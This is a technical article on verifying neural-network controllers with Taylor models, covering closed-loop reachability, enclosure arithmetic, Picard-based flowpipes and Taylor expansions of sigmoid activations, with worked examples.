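# Taylor models for neural-network controllers, and the problem of ReLU

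## The control loop and what has to be enclosed

A neural-network controller is a trained network that takes the state of a physical system, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and computes the next command. Engineers train such networks by reinforcement learning, or on examples from a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The trained network is a long formula full of fitted numbers, and an engineer can learn very little from inspecting it about whether the car will ever come too close to the one ahead. In reachability analysis, a branch of formal verification, researchers try to answer such questions by proof. Several reachability tools represent the controller by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial together with an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. That interval is usually computed using derivatives. ReLU, one of the most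 common components of neural networks, has no derivative at zero, so the usual method fails for many of the controllers that people want to verify.

### The closed loop

The physical part of the system is the plant. Its state $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, such as positions and velocities, and it changes according to a differential equation

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u),$$

where $u$ stands for the control inputs. The controller is a function $\kappa$ from states to inputs. It runs once per control step, a fixed period $\delta$. At the times $0, \delta, 2\delta, \dots$ it reads the current state and computes $u_j = \kappa(x(j\delta))$, and this input stays in force until the next reading. During step $j$ the plant therefore follows $\dot{x} = f(x, u_j)$ with a constant $u_j$. Control engineers call this a zero-order hold.

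One technical condition matters throughout. A function $g$ is Lipschitz continuous on a set if some number $L$ satisfies

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of points in the set. Any such $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $g$, and it limits how fast the function's value can change relative to its input. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, require $f$ to be Lipschitz continuous in $x$, because the differential equation then has exactly one solution from each starting state. Without outside disturbances the closed loop is then deterministic: the initial state $x_0$ and the time $t$ fix the state $\varphi(x_0, t)$. The function $\varphi$ is the flowmap of the system. It hardly ever has a formula that anyone could write down.

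Adaptive cruise control is a standard test case. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which records a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, describes a version with six state variables: the position, velocity and acceleration of a lead car and of the car behind it. The rear car's controller has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the rear car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative velocity, and it returns an acceleration command.

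### The network

The controllers here are feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through a sequence of layers and never return to an earlier one. With $z_0 = x$ as the input, layer $s$ computes

$$z_s = \sigma_s(W_s z_{s-1} + b_s), \qquad s = 1, \dots, S,$$

and the output of the last layer is the control input, $\kappa(x) = z_S$. Training sets the weight matrices $W_s$ and the bias vectors $b_s$. The activation function $\sigma_s$ acts on each neuron separately and is the only nonlinear part of the network. Three choices dominate in control:

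- sigmoid, $\sigma(y) = 1/(1 + e^{-y})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1;
- tanh, $\sigma(y) = (e^{y} - e^{-y})/(e^{y} + e^{-y})$, which rises smoothly from $-1$ to 1;
- ReLU, $\sigma(y) = \max(0, y)$, which is zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged.

Designers often leave the activation out of the last layer, and some use ReLU in one layer and tanh in another. Sigmoid and tanh have derivatives of every order. ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive inputs, so it has no derivative at zero.

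All three functions are nevertheless Lipschitz continuous. A layer with weight matrix $W$ has Lipschitz constant $\tfrac14\|W\|$ if its activation is sigmoid and $\|W\|$ if it is tanh or ReLU. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a constant for the whole network. For example, three ReLU layers whose matrices each have norm 3 give 27. The product is an upper bound on the smallest valid constant and may be much larger than it. The bound holds for ReLU even though ReLU has no derivative at its kink.

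### The question, and why tools settle for less than an exact answer

A verification task specifies a set $X_0$ of initial states, a number $K$ of control steps, and a set of states that the system must reach or avoid. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car starts between positions 90 and 110 and suddenly brakes, while the rear car starts between 10 and 11. For 5 seconds, or 50 control steps, the distance between them must stay above $10 + 1.4\,v$, where $v$ is the rear car's speed. Another benchmark, TORA, has a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it. From a small box of initial states, two of its controllers must bring the cart's position into $[-0.1, 0.2]$ and its velocity into $[-0.9, -0.6]$ within 5 seconds, or ten control steps.

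Simulation can find a failure in such a task but cannot rule one out, since each simulation starts from a single state and $X_0$ contains infinitely many. A proof has to cover the reachable set, which consists of all states $\varphi(x_0, t)$ with $x_0$ in $X_0$. If a tool could compute this set exactly, it would only have to compare the set with the target or the unsafe region.

No general method for doing so exists. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that reachability is undecidable for ReLU controllers, even with a trivial plant, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are small programs that can increase or decrease two counters and jump to another line when a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it halts. Schilling and Zimmermann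 build a ReLU network that takes the current line number and the two counters and returns their values after one instruction. The plant returns the control input as the next state, so the loop executes the program. The system reaches a state with the final line number exactly when the program halts. The construction needs only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state.

This argument needs an unlimited number of steps, whereas the tasks above stop after $K$. For a fixed $K$ and such a trivial plant, an algorithm can in principle answer the question, because a ReLU network turns a region with flat faces into finitely many regions with flat faces. The corresponding question for even one pass through the network is NP-complete, so it is hard in the worst case. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that once the plant is nonlinear, safety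 is undecidable even over a fixed time horizon, whatever the controller is.

Tools therefore compute an overapproximation, or enclosure, which is a set that contains every reachable state and may contain others. If the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe region, neither does the true reachable set, and the system is safe. If the whole enclosure lies inside the target at some step, every trajectory is in the target at that step. If the enclosure partly overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system never visits. A sound tool never certifies an unsafe system, but it may fail to certify a safe one if its enclosures are too loose.

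### The loop that the tools share

Nearly all the tools build their enclosure one control step at a time. They start from the set $\hat{X}_0 = X_0$ and do the following for $j = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$.

1. Compute a set $\hat{U}_j$ that contains $\kappa(x)$ for every $x$ in $\hat{X}_j$.
2. Enclose all solutions of $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$ over the control step that start in $\hat{X}_j$ with a constant input from $\hat{U}_j$.
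3. Evaluate this enclosure at the end of the step and call the result $\hat{X}_{j+1}$.

The enclosure in the second item is usually a series of flowpipes, each covering the reachable states over a short time interval. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) splits each control step into $N$ equal intervals, with one flowpipe for each. It treats the input as an additional variable that obeys $\dot{u} = 0$, which is the zero-order hold written as a differential equation.

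The correctness of the loop follows by induction. If $\hat{X}_j$ contains every state the system can be in at time $j\delta$, then $\hat{U}_j$ contains every command the controller can issue at that time, the flowpipes contain every resulting motion, and $\hat{X}_{j+1}$ contains every state at the next reading. The argument does not depend on how a tool finds $\hat{U}_j$, so a designer can change the method used for the network without changing the one used for the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) still has this structure, alternating between bounds on the controller and Taylor-model flowpipes for the plant.

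At least one current tool, immrax, is an exception. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four entrants on 12 benchmarks, with CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach. In the 2025 round, immrax supported only controllers that react continuously, so it analysed every benchmark without the hold. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute its differing results on two benchmarks to the missing hold.

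### Why the range of the controller is not enough

The first item of the loop does not specify what kind of object $\hat{U}_j$ is. The simplest choice is a range enclosure, usually an interval for each control input, which contains all the network's outputs but does not record which state produces which output. When the closed-loop problem came up, researchers had already built software to compute such enclosures for networks in isolation. Joining it to existing software for differential equations takes little new theory. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, warned that this simple combination suffers from severe overestimation.

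A small calculation shows where the overestimation comes from. Suppose that a single state variable $x$ lies in $[0.8, 0.9]$, that the control $u$ is always within 0.01 of $x$, and that the next quantity to compute is $x - u$. The range of $u$ is $[0.79, 0.91]$. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest $u$ from the smallest $x$ and the smallest $u$ from the largest $x$:

$$x - u \in [0.8 - 0.91,\; 0.9 - 0.79] = [-0.11,\, 0.11].$$

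But no state gives $x = 0.8$ together with $u = 0.91$. Writing $u = x + e$ with $e$ in $[-0.01, 0.01]$ keeps the link between the two, and then

$$x - u = -e \in [-0.01,\, 0.01].$$

The first interval is eleven times as wide as the second because the calculation treats $x$ and $u$ as independent. A better range tool would not have helped, since $[0.79, 0.91]$ can be exactly the set of values that $u$ takes.

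The form $u = x + e$ is a function enclosure. In general it consists of a function $g$ and an error bound $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\kappa(x) \in g(x) + [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon] \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } \hat{X}_j.$$

A function enclosure holds for each input $x$ separately, so later calculations can still cancel or combine the terms that contain $x$. A Taylor model is a function enclosure in which the approximating function $g$ is a polynomial.

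The error from losing this dependence compounds over many control steps. Suppose $x - u$ in the example is the next state, and the controller always outputs a value within 0.01 of the state it reads. From the first step on, the true state lies in $[-0.01, 0.01]$, and the function enclosure gives exactly this interval at every step. Interval arithmetic gives $\pm 0.11$ after the first step, $\pm 0.23$ after the second and $\pm 0.47$ after the third, because each step adds the width of $u$ to the width of $x$ even though $u$ nearly cancels $x$. After ten steps it gives about $\pm 61$, which makes a controller that settles the system almost at once look unstable.

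In real plants, the error can grow in other ways too. A wider $\hat{X}_{j+1}$ makes the tool bound the network over a larger region, where its output can vary more, by up to the Lipschitz constant times the region's width. The nonlinear terms of $f$ may then stretch the excess again. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2023) also observes that an enclosure that is too large slows the computation of all later control steps.

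Keeping the link between $u_j$ and the state at time $j\delta$ fixes only part of this. The variables of $\hat{X}_j$ also depend on one another, because they all evolve from the same initial state, and a tool that replaces $\hat{X}_j$ with a plain box at each reading loses this dependence. Huang and colleagues point out in the POLAR paper that without disturbances the initial state determines everything that follows, including the control input. The set of possible inputs at step $j$ is the image of $X_0$ under the single map $x_0 \mapsto \kappa(\varphi(x_0, j\delta))$. They therefore write each flowpipe as a function of $x_0$ and time, so that it encloses the state reached from each starting point.

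Work on discrete-time systems, where the plant jumps from one state to the next, makes the same distinction in different terms. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls reachability "concrete" when each step starts afresh from the previous enclosure, and notes that the result can become coarse. "Symbolic" reachability analyses several steps together. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the symbolic version carries bounds that are linear in the initial state from step to step, which preserves correlations between times and between coordinates that the concrete version discards.

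Huang and colleagues tested intervals against a function enclosure on a small nonlinear system in the ReachNN paper:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = u x_2^2 - x_1.$$

The controller had two hidden layers of twenty neurons and used both ReLU and tanh, with a control step of 0.2. The task was to show that every trajectory from $[0.8, 0.9] \times [0.5, 0.6]$ reaches $[0, 0.2] \times [0.05, 0.3]$. The input multiplies $x_2^2$, so the motion depends on which input goes with which state. When the controller's output was enclosed in an interval, the flowpipes grew uncontrollably and exceeded the tolerance at about 25 steps, although trajectories simulated from 100 random initial states showed no such growth. ReachNN fits a polynomial to the controller and bounds the error, which was about 0.015 here. It kept the flowpipes close to the simulated trajectories and proved arrival at step 35.

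That comparison covers only one system, which the designers of the winning method chose, but the broader evidence points the same way. Wang and colleagues later paired α,β-CROWN, a strong network verifier, with the flowpipe tool Flow\*, passing only output ranges between them, and the enclosures were still too wide to settle most of their benchmarks. Range enclosures do work on some problems. In their 2019 benchmark paper, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved an earlier version of the cruise-control benchmark safe with NNV, a range-based tool, in about 305 seconds on average. Function enclosures take more computation because the tool has to calculate with polynomials in several variables, whereas each interval needs only two numbers. ReachNN's proof for the two-state system took 589 seconds.

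## Taylor models and the rules for computing with them

The enclosure $u = x + e$ from the earlier example is already a small Taylor model, with the polynomial $x$ and an interval for the error $e$. For the general definition, let $D$ be a box in $n$ dimensions, that is, one interval for each of the variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A Taylor model over $D$ is a pair $(p, I)$ of a polynomial $p$ in these variables and an interval $I$, the remainder. It encloses a function $f$ if

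$$f(x) \in p(x) + I \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D.$$

For a function of one variable, the graph of $p + I$ is a band of constant height around the curve of $p$, and the whole curve of $f$ lies inside it. The order $k$ of the Taylor model is the highest degree that $p$ may have. At order 0, the polynomial is a constant and the band is a plain interval, so Taylor models generalise interval arithmetic. A function with several outputs needs one pair $(p, I)$ for each output.

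Despite the name, $p$ can be any polynomial, whether it comes from derivatives, sampled values or a guess, provided that $I$ is wide enough to cover the difference between $p$ and $f$. Some papers define the term more strictly. *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs* (Makino and Berz) requires $f$ to have continuous partial derivatives up to order $k+1$ and $p$ to be its Taylor polynomial. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) still uses a definition of this kind, in which the derivatives of $p$ and $f$ up to order $k$ must agree at the centre of $D$. Under these strict definitions, ReLU has no Taylor model on any interval with zero in its interior. Huang and colleagues leave derivatives out of their definition, and Wang and colleagues say explicitly that $p$ can be any polynomial approximation.

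One benefit of the strict definition is that the error scales with the power $k+1$ of the size of the domain, as Berz and Makino (1998) note in *Verified Integration of ODEs and Flows Using Differential Algebraic Methods*. At order 4, halving the width of the box cuts the error roughly 32-fold. This scaling is not guaranteed for an arbitrary polynomial. The rules of arithmetic hold under both definitions because they rely only on the inclusion $f(x) \in p(x) + I$.

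### From computer-assisted proofs to hybrid systems

Several groups developed this arithmetic independently. Neumaier's (2002) critical review of the field, *Taylor forms*, starts with Moore, who used Taylor expansions with error intervals in 1962. Moore computed the error bound in a separate calculation, which often made it needlessly wide. Around 1980, Lanford used a Taylor arithmetic with error bounds in a computer-assisted proof of the Feigenbaum conjecture, which concerns how certain systems become chaotic. Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer published the details of such an arithmetic in 1984. Berz and his group, whose software was designed for particle-beam physics, developed their own version and popularised it from 1996 as "Taylor models".

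Berz and Makino applied Taylor models to differential equations. Their method encloses the final state as a function of the initial state, and they ran it at orders up to twelve and verified results to as many as thirteen digits. Their best-known application, from 2001, was a verified computation of asteroid motion in the solar system.

A controlled machine often switches between several sets of equations, for example when a thermostat turns a heater on. Such systems are called hybrid. In *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2012) worked out how to carry a Taylor model across a switch, and tested the method on examples including a controller for the blood glucose of diabetic patients. A year later they presented their tool, *Flow\** (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, 2013). In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems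 with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) adopted the Taylor model framework of such tools for neural-network controllers with sigmoid and tanh activations.

### Adding, multiplying and composing

Suppose that $(p_f, I_f)$ encloses $f$ and $(p_g, I_g)$ encloses $g$ over the same box $D$. Then $f(x) = p_f(x) + e_f$ and $g(x) = p_g(x) + e_g$ at any point $x$ in $D$, for some errors $e_f$ in $I_f$ and $e_g$ in $I_g$. The errors may differ from point to point, and only their intervals are known. Every rule comes from substituting these expressions and collecting the terms that contain an error.

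For a weighted sum with constants $a$ and $b$, this gives

$$a f(x) + b g(x) = \big(a\,p_f(x) + b\,p_g(x)\big) + (a\,e_f + b\,e_g),$$

so the new polynomial is $a\,p_f + b\,p_g$ and the new remainder is $a I_f + b I_g$, computed with interval arithmetic. The weights and biases of a network layer need nothing more than this rule.

Only the polynomial parts of Taylor models can cancel. If a tool subtracts the Taylor model $(p, \pm 0.01)$ of $f$ from itself, the polynomials cancel, but the remainder becomes $\pm 0.02$ because interval arithmetic treats the two errors as unrelated, even though $f - f$ is exactly zero. A Taylor model therefore records how the output depends on the input only in $p$, and any term moved into $I$ loses that dependence.

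The product of $f$ and $g$ has four parts:

$$f(x)g(x) = p_f(x)p_g(x) + p_f(x)\,e_g + p_g(x)\,e_f + e_f e_g.$$

The first part is a polynomial, but its degree can be as high as $2k$, and after a few more multiplications it would be unmanageable. The tool therefore splits it into $p_f p_g = q + r$, where $q$ holds the terms of degree at most $k$ and $r$ the rest. It keeps $q$ and moves $r$ into the remainder. Write $B(p)$ for an interval that contains every value of $p$ on $D$. The product then has the Taylor model $(q, I)$ with

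$$I = B(p_f)\,I_g + B(p_g)\,I_f + I_f I_g + B(r).$$

Each interval in this sum contains the corresponding term at every $x$, so the sum contains the total error. Users can also apply the truncation alone to reduce a high-order Taylor model to a lower-order one that takes less computation.

As an example, take order 2 on $D = [-0.1, 0.1]$ and multiply $(1 + x, \pm 0.01)$ by $(x^2, \pm 0.01)$. The polynomials give $x^2 + x^3$. Only $x^2$ fits within order 2, and four contributions make up the remainder:

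- $p_f e_g$: the polynomial $1 + x$ lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$, and multiplying by $\pm 0.01$ gives $\pm 0.011$;
- $p_g e_f$: the polynomial $x^2$ lies in $[0, 0.01]$, which gives $\pm 0.0001$;
- $e_f e_g$: the product of the two errors gives $\pm 0.0001$;
- the truncated term $x^3$ lies in $\pm 0.001$.

They add up to $\pm 0.0122$, so the product lies in $x^2 \pm 0.0122$. Most of this comes from $g$'s existing error, multiplied by a polynomial close to 1. The upper end is exact, because at $x = 0.1$, with both errors at $0.01$, the product is $1.11 \times 0.02 = 0.0222$, which is $0.0122$ above $x^2$. The lower end is slightly loose, because the product never falls more than about $0.0105$ below $x^2$.

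Plain interval arithmetic gives $[0.89, 1.11] \times [-0.01, 0.02] = [-0.0111, 0.0222]$. The Taylor model's overall range, $[-0.0122, 0.0222]$, is a little wider, but at any single $x$ its bounds are only $0.0244$ apart, compared with $0.0333$ for the interval. The Taylor model also shows how the product depends on $x$.

Composition applies one function to the result of another, such as an activation to a neuron's input. Suppose the outer function $h$ has the Taylor model $(q, J)$ over an interval $E$, and all values of $p_f + I_f$ lie in $E$. Then $f(x)$ is in $E$, so $h(f(x))$ equals $q(f(x))$ plus an error in $J$. Since $q$ consists only of sums and products, the tool can evaluate it on $(p_f, I_f)$ with the rules above and then add $J$. The error is only guaranteed to lie in $J$ when $f(x)$ is in $E$, so a tool first has to bound the range of the inner Taylor model.

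The choice of $E$ also affects precision. Over $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the exponential function lies in $1 + y + \tfrac12 y^2 \pm 0.035$. Applying this to the Taylor model $x^2 \pm 0.01$ on $[-0.1, 0.1]$ gives $1 + x^2$ with a remainder of about $\pm 0.045$. But the input Taylor model only takes values between $-0.01$ and $0.02$. On $[-0.02, 0.02]$ the same quadratic approximates the exponential to within $0.000002$, and the remainder of the result falls to about $\pm 0.0102$, nearly all of which comes from the input's remainder. Huang and colleagues therefore compute a new approximation of each activation over the range of its inputs, layer by layer.

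Division follows from composition with $1/y$, provided the denominator's range excludes zero. In principle, these rules cover any formula made of standard functions. For instance, Le and colleagues enclose $1/\cos^2\theta$ by combining Taylor models of the cosine and of division. They warn that the error can become large when remainders pass through several Taylor models.

### Bounding the polynomial, and rounding

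The interval $B(p)$ appears three times in the product rule, and a tool needs it again before every composition. Finding the exact range of a polynomial in many variables is a hard optimisation problem, so tools compute an interval guaranteed to contain the range. The quickest way is to replace each variable by its interval. This treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent, which reintroduces, on a small scale, the error that Taylor models are meant to avoid.

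The polynomial $p(x) = x - x^2$ has range $[0, 0.25]$ on $[0, 1]$. Bounding its two terms separately gives $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1, 1]$. Rewriting it as $x(1 - x)$ gives $[0, 1]$, which is still four times as wide as the true range. If the tool multiplies a Taylor model with polynomial $p$ by another whose remainder is $\pm 0.1$, the term $B(p)\,I$ contributes $\pm 0.1$ with either of these bounds and $\pm 0.025$ with the exact range. The excess stays in the remainder, and no later step can remove it.

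In this example, substituting $y = 2x - 1$, which ranges over $[-1, 1]$, turns the polynomial into $\tfrac14(1 - y^2)$, and bounding that term by term gives the exact range, $[0, 0.25]$. Tools commonly rescale every variable to $[-1, 1]$, and Le and colleagues report that this tends to improve the approximation. Rescaling is not always enough, and Neumaier describes a further method, from Makino's doctoral thesis, for polynomials in which the linear part dominates. If $x_j$ has the coefficient $c_j$ in the linear part and the nonlinear terms together span an interval of width $d$, then the point where the polynomial is smallest lies within $d/|c_j|$, measured along $x_j$, of the corner where the linear part is smallest. The tool discards the rest of the box, rewrites the polynomial around the centre of what is left, and repeats.

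For $x + 0.1x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of $-1$. The nonlinear term has width $0.1$ and the linear coefficient is $1$, so the minimum must occur at some $x$ in $[-1, -0.9]$. Rewriting the polynomial around $-0.95$, the midpoint of this interval, and bounding it there raises the lower bound to $-0.90025$, compared with the true minimum of $-0.9$.

Neumaier concludes that a Taylor model only reduces the problem of bounding a function to that of bounding a polynomial, so the result is as good or as bad as the method used to bound the polynomial. He also cautions against large boxes, on which a Taylor model can be worse than naive interval arithmetic. For example, the third-order Taylor polynomial of the sine function at zero, $x - x^3/6$, is close to the sine near zero but equals about $-15.8$ at $x = 5$, so on $[-5, 5]$ the remainder would have to be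 many times larger than the range of the sine. He thinks the proper use of Taylor models is for complicated functions whose inputs are uncertain by a few per cent. A verification tool can split a larger initial set into smaller boxes and treat each one separately.

Computers add a further source of error because they store numbers to a limited number of digits. Storing $\tfrac13 x^2$ as $0.3333x^2$ changes the polynomial, so the claimed enclosure may no longer hold. On $[-1, 1]$ the change is at most $0.00004$, and widening the remainder by that amount restores the guarantee. COSY INFINITY, the Berz group's software, takes this approach, storing coefficients as ordinary floating-point numbers and adding a bound on all the rounding errors to the remainder. The remainder's endpoints must also be rounded safely, so interval software rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. Eckmann and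 his colleagues instead made each coefficient a very narrow interval. Neumaier found no convincing evidence that floating-point coefficients are an essential improvement over narrow intervals, since for inputs of any substantial width rounding affects only the last digits.

### Enclosing the solutions of a differential equation

The rules so far need a formula to start from, and the flowmap of a plant usually has none. A Taylor model for it has to come from the differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x)$ itself. The equation has an equivalent form as an integral, which suggests the following operation on a candidate solution $g(x_0, t)$:

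$$P(g)(x_0, t) = x_0 + \int_0^t f\big(g(x_0, s)\big)\,ds.$$

This is the Picard operator. The true solution is the only function it leaves unchanged. Applying it to a Taylor model takes only the arithmetic above and the integration of a polynomial, which turns $s^m$ into $t^{m+1}/(m+1)$. Over a time step of length $h$, an interval $J$ under the integral becomes $J \cdot [0, h]$.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on $\dot{x} = 1 + x^2$ with $x_0$ in $[0, 0.5]$. They start from the constant guess $g_0 = x_0$, apply the operator repeatedly and drop all terms of degree above 4:

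$$g_1 = x_0 + t + x_0^2 t, \qquad g_2 = x_0 + t + x_0^2 t + x_0 t^2 + \tfrac13 t^3.$$

The next application returns $g_2$ again, so $p = g_2$ is the polynomial part. In general, finding the polynomial part of order $k$ takes at most $k$ applications. The polynomial $p$ comes with no guarantee yet, because it does not account for the dropped terms.

The tool finds a remainder by guessing an interval $I$ and checking it. It applies the Picard operator to $p + I$, this time bounding every truncated term with an interval, and obtains $p + J$. If $J$ lies inside $I$, then $I$ is a valid remainder. Berz and Makino justify this with Schauder's theorem that a continuous map from a convex, compact set of functions into itself leaves at least one function in the set unchanged. Here the set consists of functions within the band $p + I$, and an unchanged function is a solution of the differential equation.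 Since each initial state has only one solution, that solution lies in the band.

In the example, Chen and colleagues try $I = [-1, 1]$ for times up to $0.2$ and get $J = [-0.6, 0.82]$, so the check succeeds. $J$ is then also a valid remainder, and the tool can keep applying the operator for as long as the interval keeps shrinking. With exact bounds on the polynomial, repeating this shrinks the interval to roughly $[0, 0.03]$. The exact solution, $\tan(t + \arctan x_0)$, exceeds $p$ by less than $0.01$ over the whole domain, so the final bound is about three times the true error.

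The Taylor model $(p, I)$ is the flowpipe for this time step. Setting $t = h$ gives the states at the end of the step, which form the initial set for the next. The tool can express every later flowpipe in terms of the original $x_0$ by composing Taylor models. This greatly reduces the wrapping effect, the growth that comes from enclosing a transformed set in a new box at every step.

If the check fails, the tool can try a wider interval, a shorter time step or a higher order. Flow\* automates the last two choices. The user sets the largest acceptable remainder and a range of step lengths, and the tool starts with the longest step and halves it until the check succeeds. It can also keep the step fixed and raise the order, starting with the state variables whose error is too large. Chen and colleagues found that adapting the order was faster than adapting the step on all eleven of their hybrid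 benchmarks. On one of these, a model of a vessel moving through a fluid, Flow\* took 138 seconds with fixed settings, 57 with adaptive steps and 32 with adaptive orders.

They also compared Flow\* with VNODE-LP, an established tool that encloses solutions in boxes, on ten problems with two to nine variables. VNODE-LP could not handle the full initial sets, so they split these into smaller pieces. Even then, it failed or ran for more than an hour on four problems, while Flow\* finished all ten in under 15 minutes each. Where both succeeded, the final intervals were about equally wide, and VNODE-LP was faster on the smallest problem. The comparison comes from the designers of Flow\*, but it suggests that the main advantage of Taylor models is that they can handle larger initial sets.

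For a plant with a controller, the right-hand side is $f(x, u)$, so the Picard operator needs enclosures of both $x$ and $u$. The controller's Taylor model $p_u(x_0) + I_u$ provides the enclosure of $u$, and the terms of $p_u$ combine with those of the state. A range enclosure of $u$ amounts to a Taylor model with a constant polynomial, which leaves the whole variation of the control input in the remainder. For the plant $\dot{x} = u$ with a control step of $0.1$, a controller remainder of $\pm 0.01$ adds $\pm 0.001$ to the remainder of the state. The network then takes that state, including its remainder, as input at the next control step.

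### The price of keeping polynomials

A polynomial of degree at most $k$ in $n$ variables has up to

$$\binom{n+k}{k} = \frac{(n+k)!}{n!\,k!}$$

monomials, each with its own coefficient. For the cruise-control benchmark, with six initial state variables and order 4, that is $\binom{10}{4} = 210$. During the flowpipe computation time is a seventh variable, and the number rises to 330. A plant with twelve states, the largest size that Wang and colleagues tested, needs up to 1,820 coefficients at the same order, even without time. These are upper limits, and as Neumaier notes, both storage and work can be much smaller when many coefficients are zero.

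Multiplication takes the most computation. Multiplying two full polynomials with 210 terms each produces 44,100 pairs of monomials, of which only 1,820 have a combined degree of 4 or less. The tool has to bound the rest and put them into the remainder. A tool that computes a Taylor model for each of the cruise controller's 100 neurons has to handle up to 21,000 coefficients at every control step.

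## Carrying a Taylor model through a network with smooth activations

Once a tool has a Taylor model for the activation function, it can carry a Taylor model through a network layer using only the rules for sums, products and composition. Taylor's theorem provides the activation model for sigmoid and tanh, so the tool can process networks with these activations one layer at a time.

### One layer at a time

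At the start of a control step, the tool has a Taylor model for each network input in terms of the initial state $x_0$. Let $(p, I)$ be the list of Taylor models entering a layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias vector $b$. The tool then does the following.

1. Apply the weights and biases. The weighted sums have the Taylor models $(q, J)$, with $q = Wp + b$ and $J = WI$.
2. For each neuron, compute an interval $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$ that contains every value of its weighted sum $z$.
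3. Replace the activation by its Taylor polynomial of order $k$ about the midpoint $c$ of that interval.
4. Bound the error of this polynomial over the whole of $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$.
5. Substitute the neuron's Taylor model from $(q, J)$ into the polynomial, using the composition rule, and add the error bound to the remainder.
6. Pass the results to the next layer.

The last layer gives a Taylor model $p_u(x_0) + I_u$ of the control input, which the Picard operator can use directly. Each layer's Taylor models hold for every $x_0$ if the previous layer's do, so the final one holds too.

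The tool uses the intervals $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$ only to choose $c$ and to bound the error. As Ivanov and colleagues emphasise in their 2020 article, each layer passes on polynomials rather than range enclosures, so the control input remains linked to the initial state.

The tool expands each activation function separately and composes the expansions, rather than expanding the network as a whole. A Taylor expansion of the entire cruise controller, which has five inputs, would have 35 different third-order partial derivatives. To bound the error at order 2, the tool would have to bound each of them over the whole input box, and each is a long sum of products running through all the layers. An activation function has one variable, so it has a single third derivative, with the same short formula at every neuron.

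The weights and biases add no approximation error, but they enlarge the remainders. If 20 neurons each have a remainder of $\pm 0.0035$ and the next neuron gives each of them a weight of $0.5$ or $-0.5$, its weighted sum has a remainder of $\pm 0.035$, because the interval must cover the case where all 20 errors push the sum in the same direction. A sigmoid has slope at most $\tfrac14$, so the activation reduces this remainder to about $\pm 0.009$ and adds its own approximation error.

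Huang and colleagues use the same loop in POLAR. For smooth activations, both the polynomial and its error bound can come from derivatives.

### Taylor's theorem and its error term

Let $c$ and $z$ be two different points. Suppose that the $k$-th derivative of $f$ exists and is continuous on the closed interval between them, and that the derivative of order $k+1$ exists at every point strictly between them. Then there is a point $\xi$ strictly between $c$ and $z$ such that

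$$f(z) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{f^{(i)}(c)}{i!}(z-c)^i + \frac{f^{(k+1)}(\xi)}{(k+1)!}(z-c)^{k+1}.$$

The sum is the Taylor polynomial of order $k$, and the last term is the Lagrange form of the remainder. For $k = 0$ the formula is the mean value theorem, by which the average slope between two points equals the slope at some point between them.

The point $\xi$ changes with $z$, and the theorem does not give its position. The tool therefore bounds the derivative over the whole range. If $|f^{(k+1)}| \le M$ throughout $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$, and $r$ is half the width of that interval, then the polynomial about the midpoint is wrong by at most

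$$\frac{M\,r^{k+1}}{(k+1)!}.$$

Expanding about the midpoint keeps the greatest distance from $c$ as small as possible.

The condition on the derivatives must hold over the whole range, not just at the expansion point $c$. Ivanov and colleagues state the theorem for a function that is $k+1$ times differentiable at $c$, which is too weak in general because a function can have every derivative at $c$ and still have a corner elsewhere in the range. Their method is unaffected, since sigmoid and tanh have derivatives of every order everywhere.

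### The sigmoid on $[-1, 1]$

The derivatives of the sigmoid are polynomials in the sigmoid itself:

$$\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma), \qquad \sigma'' = \sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\sigma), \qquad \sigma''' = \sigma(1-\sigma)(1-6\sigma+6\sigma^2).$$

At zero, $\sigma = \tfrac12$, so the first three derivatives are $\tfrac14$, $0$ and $-\tfrac18$. The first-order Taylor polynomial about zero is $0.5 + 0.25z$. On $[-1, 1]$ the second derivative is largest in size at the endpoints, at about $0.091$, so the error is at most $0.091/2 \approx 0.045$.

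The tool can get a better bound for the same polynomial by using the third derivative. The sigmoid's second derivative is zero at $z = 0$, so $0.5 + 0.25z$ is also its second-order Taylor polynomial. On $[-1, 1]$, the absolute value of the third derivative is largest at zero, where it is $0.125$, which gives an error bound of $0.125/6 \approx 0.021$. The true error reaches about $0.019$ at the ends of the interval, so this bound is only slightly larger than necessary. The sigmoid therefore has the Taylor model $(0.5 + 0.25z,\ \pm 0.021)$ on $[-1, 1]$.

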